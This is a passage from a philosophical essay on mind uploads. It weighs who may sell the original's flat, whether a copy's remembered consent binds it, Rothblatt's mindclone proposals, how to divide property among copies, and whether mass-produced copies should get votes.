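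The buyer still doesn't know whose answer to accept. A machine could copy all of Ines's memories and hopes without taking any from her, but it couldn't copy her right to refuse the buyer without taking part of that right away, because part of having it is that nobody else can accept for her.

| View | Who continues the Ines of Friday? | Who may sell the flat? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The woman at home | The woman at home |
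| Psychology without branching | Neither | Neither, until the law reassigns it |
| Nozick's closest continuer | The woman at home, while she remains closest | The woman at home |
| Lewis's shared past | Both, as two people all along | Both together |
| Cerullo's branching identity | Both | Both, with no rule for disputes |
| Walker's type and token | Both as a type, only the woman at home as a token | The woman at home, if ownership follows the token |
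| Parfit | Both have what matters in survival | The theory leaves this open |

None of these views lets the upload sell the flat over Ines's objection, so the buyer doesn't need to know which is true. A further, practical reason to keep authority with the original is that otherwise anyone who stole Ines's scan could run ten uploads and outvote her about her own home.

The upload has a much better claim if the scan killed Ines and only one copy is running. Most psychological views then imply that the upload is Ines, while on a biological view the flat belongs to her estate. The upload's rivals would be her heirs, who can't claim to be Ines either. If the law lets an upload own property, Ines could prevent a lot of trouble by deciding before the scan what the upload and her heirs should each get.

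### Giving orders to a person

The upload loses the argument about the flat, but it doesn't need to inherit authority over its own life. If authority over a life belongs to whoever is living it, and the upload is a conscious person, then the upload has had that authority since it woke up on Saturday.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the person who was scanned. An upload could be conscious and still be a new person. If so, the original would have no more right to make it work than one identical twin has to make the other work.

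If the upload is conscious, using it as a proxy means directing a person. Ines can make a scheduling bot work all weekend without depriving anyone of the weekend. A faithful upload doing the same work would get bored and lonely as she does, and it would remember her plans for Sunday.

The upload could still agree to act for Ines. Garcia-Godinez requires a proxy to accept the role, which today's software may be unable to do, but an upload could accept it because it could also refuse. It could then share the blame for what it did, and Ines would owe it the kinds of things people owe those who work for them.

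### Consent before the copy

Suppose that before the scan, Ines signed an agreement that her upload would do the hospital's paperwork for a year and the hospital would pay Ines the salary. The upload then refuses to start. The hospital replies that the upload has already consented, and the upload admits that it remembers signing.

Whether this was the upload's own consent depends on who the upload is. On a biological view, the upload only remembers Ines agreeing and never agreed to anything itself. That memory doesn't bind it, just as it wouldn't bind you if a surgeon put it in your head. On Lewis's or Cerullo's view, the upload can truthfully say that it signed, but also that it bought the flat, and it has as good a claim to the salary as Ines does. If Ines treats her signature as the upload's own, she can't consistently deny its claim to the salary on the grounds that it is someone else.

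Lewis's account makes the agreement harder to interpret. If two people shared every thought on Friday, neither could make a promise about herself alone. Lewis similarly thought that their wish to survive could only be a wish that at least one of them would. The woman at home also remembers saying "I will do the paperwork", and it may have meant only that one of them would do it.

Even if the upload did agree, it should be able to withdraw. Common-law courts generally won't force an employee to keep working, although they may make her pay for breaking a contract. Ines could resign from the hospital on her first Saturday, so it would be strange if a copy that dislikes paperwork as much as she does had to continue until next year. If the hospital loses money because the upload withdraws, Ines should pay, because she made the promise and was going to keep the salary.

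The agreement differs from a Ulysses contract, though a defender might compare the two. Ines was poorly informed, since she couldn't know what it would be like to be an upload. She also stood to gain a year's salary while she stayed at home and the upload did the work, whereas a person who binds herself normally bears the burden as well as getting the benefit. If the hospital ran ten copies, ten of the eleven people who remember signing would spend the year working on forms.

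If Ines expected on Friday that she could wake up as either the original or the upload, she had to consider what the year would be like for both, which gave her a reason to make the terms fair. An agreement made with that expectation carries more weight. But someone who holds a biological view of identity expects to wake up at home whatever she signs, and may not think about the upload at all.

She might also say that she would never have made the upload without the agreement, and that a year of paperwork is better than not existing. That may well be true, but it would also be true of a child whose parents had him only to work on their farm, and he would still be free to leave when he grew up.

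The upload will probably be willing, because it remembers why the idea seemed sensible and has Ines's sense of obligation. That is enough to justify asking it on Saturday whether it still agrees. Carboncopies, an organisation that works towards brain emulation, includes informed consent for patients in its ethical framework. A patient can consent to having her brain scanned, but only the upload can consent to what happens to it afterwards.

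The right to withdraw would mean little if somebody turned off the server when the upload refused to work. The upload would need a way to reach people other than Ines and the hospital, and enough computing time to go on living after it refused. It would also need protection from being reset, which no employer can do to a human worker. Each morning, the hospital could restart the upload from the copy saved on Friday, minutes after Ines signed, so that it had always just agreed and never had time to regret it. Anyone who thinks remembered consent is sufficient has to accept this arrangement, and that seems to me a good reason to think remembered consent is insufficient.

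### When nobody can tell

So far we have assumed that the upload is conscious. In practice, people might build one, talk to it for months and still not know whether it is. Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave consciousness out of their report, and measuring how well a model predicts neural activity wouldn't settle the question.

One argument that an upload of Ines would be conscious rests on a thought experiment in which tiny machines replace her neurons one at a time and do exactly the same job. Her behaviour never changes. If her experience faded during the process, she would still insist that she could see the colour of the curtains, and it seems hard to believe that she could be so wrong about herself. John Searle objected that a computer can't think merely by running a program, just as a person can't understand Chinese merely by following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols.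 The argument about neurons seems somewhat stronger to many philosophers, but it mainly shows that fading experience would be strange, which doesn't make it impossible.

The upload's testimony about its own consciousness is also hard to assess. It would say it was conscious, because Ines would. A language model can produce the same claim, but it learned to talk about experience from human writing. A faithful emulation would report a headache through the same chain of causes that leads Ines to report one. That makes its testimony considerably better evidence than a chatbot's, although someone who agrees with Searle will think the upload would report the headache without feeling it.

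Since the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad, people can decide how to treat the upload before they know. If it isn't conscious and the hospital lets it refuse, the hospital has to find someone else to do its paperwork. If it is conscious and the hospital makes it work, the hospital is forcing a person to labour. Suppose forcing a person is 50 times as bad as losing the paperwork, and let *p* be the probability that the upload is conscious. Letting it refuse is then the better choice whenever:

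50 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/51, which is about 2%

The factor of 50 is invented, and with a large enough number the same reasoning could protect a calculator. There has to be some positive reason to think a thing might be conscious. Mineault flatly denies that today's virtual fly brains are conscious, though one online commenter worried that people were torturing them. A faithful copy of a whole human brain would be very different, because we already know the original is conscious.

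Caution of this kind supports some protections much better than others. Letting the upload refuse work and keeping it free from pain burdens other people fairly little if it turns out to feel nothing. Giving it half of Ines's flat would take a great deal from her, and uncertainty about its consciousness doesn't strengthen its claim to the flat. If Ines can no longer afford to run it, she should pause it and store the file rather than delete it, so that a mistake could still be corrected. But an indefinite pause is not much better for the upload than deletion, so someone should have to review it after a fixed time. The reviewer should be neither Ines, who would save money if the upload turned out not to be conscious, nor the hospital.

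## Rules for originals and uploads that live side by side

If the upload keeps running, it and Ines will have to share a past. On Saturday, two people remember the single mortgage, reputation and electoral roll entry that existed on Friday. The most detailed plan for such pairs comes from Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer who founded Sirius Satellite Radio and the drug company United Therapeutics. She thinks the law should treat each pair as one person.

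Rothblatt describes "mindclones" in *What Are Mindclones?* (2009). Software would build a mindclone from a "mindfile" of someone's recorded thoughts and memories, whereas an upload would come from a scan of her brain. Nobody has made a mindclone. Kirkus Reviews found BINA48, a robot modelled on Rothblatt's wife, not much more accomplished than Apple's Siri. Rothblatt assumes that a mindclone would be conscious, so her rules can be tried on uploads too.

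### One person in two forms

In *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010), a post on her Mindclones blog, Rothblatt proposes that a government agency should issue a mindclone with an identity document once it passes three tests:

1. The original swears that for at least a year the mindclone has shown the same personality, memories, feelings, beliefs and values as she has.
2. The mindclone shows that its mindfile was large enough, and that the software met government standards, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective.
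3. Psychologists who specialise in conscious software confirm that the two share an identity, after seeing them for perhaps an hour a week for at least a year.

The original must also accept that any reward or penalty the mindclone receives is also hers. None of the tests measures whether the mindclone wants the arrangement. Until the mindclone passes the tests, Rothblatt calls it a "beman", and its creator owes it the duties a parent owes a child.

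She expects most originals and their uploads to synchronise their memories constantly. Others will choose to live apart, but she thinks even these pairs remain one person. If you spent ten years in Ethiopia and then ten in China, an old friend would find you changed each time but would still recognise you.

This comparison is weak because the Ethiopian and Chinese versions of you never meet, so they can't disagree about selling a flat. Rothblatt (2012) has a better reply in *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*. A single brain also holds conflicting wishes, and we say that someone is "of two minds" without concluding that she is two people. But someone who is torn about selling settles the matter when she signs, whereas Ines and her mindclone could sign different contracts on the same afternoon. If they synchronised their memories, Ines would know exactly why the mindclone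 needs the money, but she might still want to keep the flat.

Rothblatt also answers people who fear losing control of their lives to a mindclone. She says that couples marry even though they will share a bank account, and that we will know our mindclones far better than our fiancés. But if a husband empties the account, his wife can take him to court because they are legally two people. If Ines and her mindclone are legally one, it is hard to see how either could steal from the other. The scheme has no rule for whose decision stands, so in practice whoever signed first would decide.

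### Punishing one for the other's act

Suppose the mindclone steals $30,000 from the hospital while Ines is working on the ward. Under Rothblatt's scheme, the penalty falls on Ines too. If they synchronise every evening, she will learn of the theft that evening and can report it, but she couldn't have prevented it. Rothblatt seems to have become less sure that the original should share the penalty. In a later interview with Knowledge at Wharton, her list of open legal questions included whether the original is responsible for everything a mindclone does.

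It is reasonable for an original and an upload to share some responsibility for each other's actions. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that we already hold people responsible for what they did years ago, and that two copies may resemble each other more than a person resembles her younger self. They tentatively suggest that related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, such as those over intellectual property or reputation. A fine could similarly come out of money the copies hold in common. Prison is different, because a copy would lose years of her own life for something she didn't do.

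Crimes committed before the copying need another rule. In 1997, someone on a mailing list worried that if the police arrested only the original, criminals would rush to use duplication chambers. A reply in the thread, *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, said the copies could be tried together without difficulty, like other defendants, though it would get odd if they pleaded differently. In another post, Anders Sandberg thought all copies were equally responsible for their shared past and should be punished.

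Guilt should pass from a wrongdoer to every later copy. In a story from Conscious Entities (2015), a criminal robot copies itself to an internal store and back every three seconds. If each restored copy counted as new and innocent, the police would have only three seconds to catch it. But guilt shouldn't pass to a copy that already existed when the wrong was done. Copying also shouldn't multiply a debt. If Ines took $30,000 from a hospital on Thursday and a technician copied her on Friday, both she and the copy may deserve a sentence, but the hospital should get its money back only once.

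### Ending the other

Rothblatt's 2010 post treats a mindclone that diverges from its original as mentally ill. The original could send it for repair or, in the worst cases, have it terminated painlessly. She says the termination wouldn't be murder, because the mindclone is part of the original's identity, which would survive. The mindclone could do the same to the original.

She admits the irony that killing an uncertified beman would be murder while killing a certified mindclone wouldn't. She argues that the law gives people a lot of freedom to harm themselves. Prosecutors rarely charge someone who survives a suicide attempt, but anyone who nearly asphyxiates his twin brother goes to prison.

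But a person who attempts suicide wants to die, at least at that moment, and the mindclone may not. Rothblatt herself doubts that society would tolerate killing bemans once people had heard them beg for their lives, and a certified mindclone could beg too. Her rule would also make disagreement dangerous, because Ines could call the mindclone's wish to sell the flat a software fault and have it removed, and the mindclone could say the same about her.

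One reader of *What Are Mindclones?* imagined a gunman who makes you choose whether he shoots you or a perfect robot replica with your mind. The reader thought you would have him shoot the replica, because it isn't you. In a reply, someone who appears to be Rothblatt accepts that the original would feel pain the copy didn't, but compares this to pain you felt last year and don't feel now. That may be a fair point about identity, but it doesn't help decide whether either one may be deleted, because the original and the copy are two beings who can each want to go on living.

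Rothblatt also expects such killings to be rare. In an October 2010 Mindclones post, she says that people don't usually kill their own families and that programmers will make mindclones care about their originals' happiness. But laws against murder exist for the rare cases. And if programmers add affection that the original lacked, the mindclone isn't a faithful copy.

Martine Rothblatt may have dropped the rule by 2014. The Escapist's *Would You Clone Your Mind to Live Forever?*, a review of her book *Virtually Human* from that year, says she argues that deleting a mindclone should carry the same penalties as abusing a mind in a human brain. If those penalties also apply to people who delete their own mindclones, her position is a great improvement on the earlier rule.

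### Divorce

Rothblatt's views on separation also changed. In 2009 she thought a single identity would "always" span the original and the upload. By 2012 she would let a version that wanted its own legal identity go to court, where psychologists would testify that it had become different enough to count as a new person. She compared this to no-fault divorce and suspected the vast majority of versions would stay together. *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones*, Hiscott's 2014 interview about the book, reported that such divorces might happen as often as half the time.

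*Virtually Human* holds that a mindclone is the same person as its original. According to The Escapist, the two would "cast the same vote" and receive the same jury summons. The quoted phrase could mean that they share one ballot or only that they would vote alike, but sharing a ballot fits much better with having one legal identity.

These positions are consistent if two beings can stop being one person in law while remaining one in some deeper sense. In 2012 Rothblatt called even the constant identity of a single brain a useful "fiction", and a court can end a legal fiction when it stops being useful. But her test for ending a shared legal identity is odd. A mindclone has to prove that it has changed, so a perfectly faithful one that hated the arrangement might lose, even though similarity is no reason to keep two beings legally joined. Under the 2010 rules, its original could also have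 it "repaired" before the hearing. Either of them should be able to end the arrangement on request, and neither should be able to alter or switch off the other.

The hardest disagreements may come when the original has dementia. The Escapist says the book raises but doesn't explore the question of whether a mindclone could ever overrule an original with Alzheimer's. According to Nextgov's *Could We All Have Cyber Doppelgängers in the Future?* (2015), Rothblatt predicted at a forum that year that mindclones of people with failing minds would claim to be those people and to have "a right to continue our activity as citizens".

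A mindclone of Margo could say that it was Margo, remembered refusing treatment and still refused it. It would be an excellent witness to what she used to want. But Margo has pneumonia, and the mindclone would not experience the infection or the antibiotics. It should decide for her only if she appointed it while she was competent, and then under the same limits as any other surrogate. If it stood to get her savings, someone else should decide.

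### Other places to draw the line

The simplest alternative is to treat the original and the upload as separate people from the moment of copying. Each would run its own life, answer for its own later crimes and have the law's full protection against the other. This fits the argument that an upload has authority over its own life but not over the original's flat. The main drawback is that every copy becomes a new person, even one made for a ten-minute errand. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that it may be unclear whether an almost exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one.

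Another approach would keep an original and their upload legally united until they had diverged by a set amount. This sounds sensible for a copy that is a minute old, but a fast upload might live through years in a week, and a pair could delay the separation by synchronising. Ines and her upload disagreed about the flat by Saturday lunchtime, long before they would have reached any plausible threshold, so this scheme would still need another rule to settle their dispute.

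People could also agree on terms before they are copied. Sandberg suggested that they might divide their property in advance, as in a will. Ines could specify that she keeps the flat, that the upload gets $20,000 and that her brother settles any arguments over the furniture. Such a contract works well for things she already owns. It can't commit the upload to a year of paperwork, because the upload would remember agreeing to the work but Ines was the one who agreed. The contract therefore works best as an addition to a rule that treats the upload as a separate person.

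| Scheme | Whose decision stands on the flat? | Who is punished for a later crime? | May one end the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothblatt's 2010 rules | Whoever acts first | Both | Yes |
| Separate from copying | The owner's, normally the original's | The one who did it | No |
| Separate after a set divergence | Unsettled before the threshold, then the owner's | Unsettled before the threshold, then the one who did it | Unsettled before the threshold, then no |
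| Contract plus separate personhood | Whoever the contract names | The one who did it | No |

### A café and three copies

Suppose Leila's café is worth $100,000, she owes the bank $40,000 and she makes three uploads of herself. Four people now remember opening the café. If they divide everything equally, each gets:

($100,000 − $40,000) ÷ 4 = $15,000

| Rule | Leila's share | Each upload's share | Who decides whether to sell the café? |
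|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ownership | A quarter of a $60,000 pool | The same | A vote of all four |
| All to the original | $60,000 | Nothing | Leila |
| Equal division | $15,000 | $15,000 | Each decides about her own quarter |

One argument for equal division, which ShawnJ99 (1997) quoted in the mailing-list thread, is that the copy did as much as the original to earn the money. If the uploads are new people, though, they only remember earning it. A stronger argument is that Leila chose to create three people with her tastes and no income, but this fails if she didn't choose. If a thief ran her stolen scan three times, equal division would cost her $45,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that governments could ban attempts to simulate a living person without consent. Governments should also deny unauthorised copies any share of the original's property and require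 the thief to support them.

The bank would object to equal division too. It lent $40,000 to one woman with a café and would now have four borrowers who owed $10,000 each, one of whom might spend everything on server time and be unable to repay. If Leila repays the loan before the division, each of the four still ends up with $15,000 and the bank loses nothing. Otherwise, the bank should be able to collect the full $40,000 from any of them who has it.

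Now suppose Leila owed $160,000. Equal division would give each upload a net debt of $15,000 on the day it woke up. Children don't normally have to pay a dead parent's debts out of their own pockets, and uploads shouldn't have to pay for loans they only remember taking out. Leila also shouldn't be able to keep the café and leave the loan with an upload, and courts can already undo transfers meant to cheat creditors.

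The rule for dividing the money also matters if one of the uploads makes two more copies. If all six people divided the $60,000 again, they would get $10,000 each, and three of them would have lost $5,000 because of someone else's decision. If the upload had to divide only its own $15,000, it and its copies would have $5,000 each and nobody else would lose anything. The second rule is much fairer, and it discourages careless copying.

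Pooling might suit copies who trust each other. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economy run by uploads, which he calls ems. He expects all the copies of one human to form a "clan", and thinks clans could handle finance, legal liability and political representation for their members. But Leila's three uploads could outvote her and sell the café. If one upload sided with her, the vote would be tied. So pooling should require everyone's agreement, including the uploads' after they wake up, and members should be able to withdraw their shares.

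Leaving everything with Leila is the best default because it protects her from unwanted copies and avoids confusion at the bank. But an upload with no money can't pay for a server, so it can't really refuse whatever work Leila offers. She should have to put, say, a year's running costs for each upload into an account the upload controls. This could be fairly cheap. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month would run ten digital minds for a year.

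Bostrom and Shulman also warn that if people can copy minds freely, competition could push wages down to the cost of running a machine. An upload might then spend its whole life working just to stay switched on, and humans couldn't live on such wages. A universal basic income would run out of money if anyone could create a thousand new claimants overnight. They therefore think societies will have to regulate the copying of minds regardless of its effect on elections.

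### Ten thousand copies for two days

In Cato Unbound's *Don’t Let the Robots Distract You* (2018), David Friedman imagines an AI that is a citizen of a democracy. Just before election day, it rents 10,000 computers for two days and loads a copy of itself onto each one. He asks whether it gets 10,000 votes, and whether it has committed mass suicide or mass murder when the computers go back to their owner. He also extends his questions about copies to uploaded humans, but doesn't claim to answer them.

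If every copy gets a vote, someone could swing the election in a fair-sized city by running 10,000 copies for two days. At a hypothetical rent of $20 a day for each computer, the votes would cost $40 each, or $400,000 in total. The copies would nearly all vote the same way, since they would have had only two days to develop opinions of their own. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation".

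A waiting period would help. Rothblatt (2009) compares new software minds to immigrants and would give them citizenship after a "real-life test", which *Mindclone Technoselves* describes as living for a year according to a claimed identity while regularly seeing mental health professionals. For 10,000 copies, renting a computer for each would cost $73 million for the year at the same price, and weekly one-hour sessions would take psychologists 520,000 hours.

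The year has to be a year of the upload's own experience, however. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's argument that the cost of running an upload rises roughly in line with its speed. If this also holds below human speed, 10,000 copies running at one ten-thousandth of that speed would cost about as much as one upload running at human speed, and each would experience a calendar year as about 53 minutes.

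Another option is to give each lineage, meaning an original and all her copies, a single vote. Making copies then adds no votes, but somebody has to decide how to cast the shared one. If the majority decides, two uploads can outvote Ines. If each member gets an equal fraction, she has half a vote after one copy and almost none after 10,000.

Giving the original and the upload half a vote each is also unfair to an upload that has had its own job and friends, and paid its own taxes, for thirty years. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind much like an adult human's, who lives under laws and economic arrangements in which she has no say. She seems to have much the same interest in political participation as anyone else, and half a vote would only partly meet it. It would also be strange to halve Ines's vote because her copy has political views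 too.

Counting lineages may even be impossible. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that "one person, one vote" assumes we can readily count people, and that we can't readily count systems able to copy themselves and merge at will. If an upload of Ines merged with an upload of Leila, the result would belong to both lineages or to neither.

Limits on copying would deal with the problem earlier. The state could license each new upload, and Friedman's AI would not get permission for 10,000. If it made them anyway, Bostrom and Shulman suggest the law might restrict the political power of illegal copies, even though they have the same moral status as other minds. This is hard on the copies, who broke no law. But if they could vote, the person who made them would get what he wanted. The copies should keep every protection against harm but wait longer for the vote.

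Bostrom and Shulman accept that enforcing these rules would require governments to monitor what happens inside private computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime it finds and then discards its memories of the search. People would have to trust whoever ran the inspector, and it couldn't search servers in a country that refused to let it in.

Limits alone don't guarantee that an upload votes freely. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) objects to votes for corporations partly because the people who run them would gain extra votes. An employer who could switch off a thousand uploads would have similar power over their votes. An upload should therefore have secure funding for its running costs and a private ballot before it votes.

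The best arrangement is probably to license copying and let each lawful upload vote separately once it has lived independently for a year by its own clock. Until then, only the original would vote. Suppose one of Friedman's copies is persuaded by the other candidate on its second day. With one vote per copy, it could vote for her. With a majority vote inside the lineage, the other copies would almost certainly outvote it. Under this arrangement, neither it nor the copies that disagreed with it could vote yet.

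The copy would also have a claim not to be switched off that evening. If copies are people, shutting them down against their will is mass killing, even if the original agreed to it beforehand. Saving them first would be better if someone had a duty to run them again. Hanson thinks short-lived copies might see their end as more like forgetting an afternoon than dying. Some might, and a copy that still wanted to stop when the time came would have a better claim to have chosen it. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent doesn't reliably protect minds that others can copy. Employers would copy whoever agreed most readily, and soon most of the workforce would be people who never refused.

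Uploads that outlive their originals raise the same problem more slowly. According to The Escapist, Rothblatt accepts that mindclone voters may eventually outnumber the living, but she expects the newly dead to keep bringing in fresh ideas. If the same number of people joined every year and none left, after fifty years only a fifth of mindclone voters would have joined in the last ten, and they would need to persuade many of the others for their ideas to prevail.

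Even if uploads arrive soon, they may not get the right to vote soon. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would want such minds to have basic protection from harm, but only 30% would support further civil rights. Rules about deletion and property will therefore probably be needed while uploads still depend on human voters to make them.
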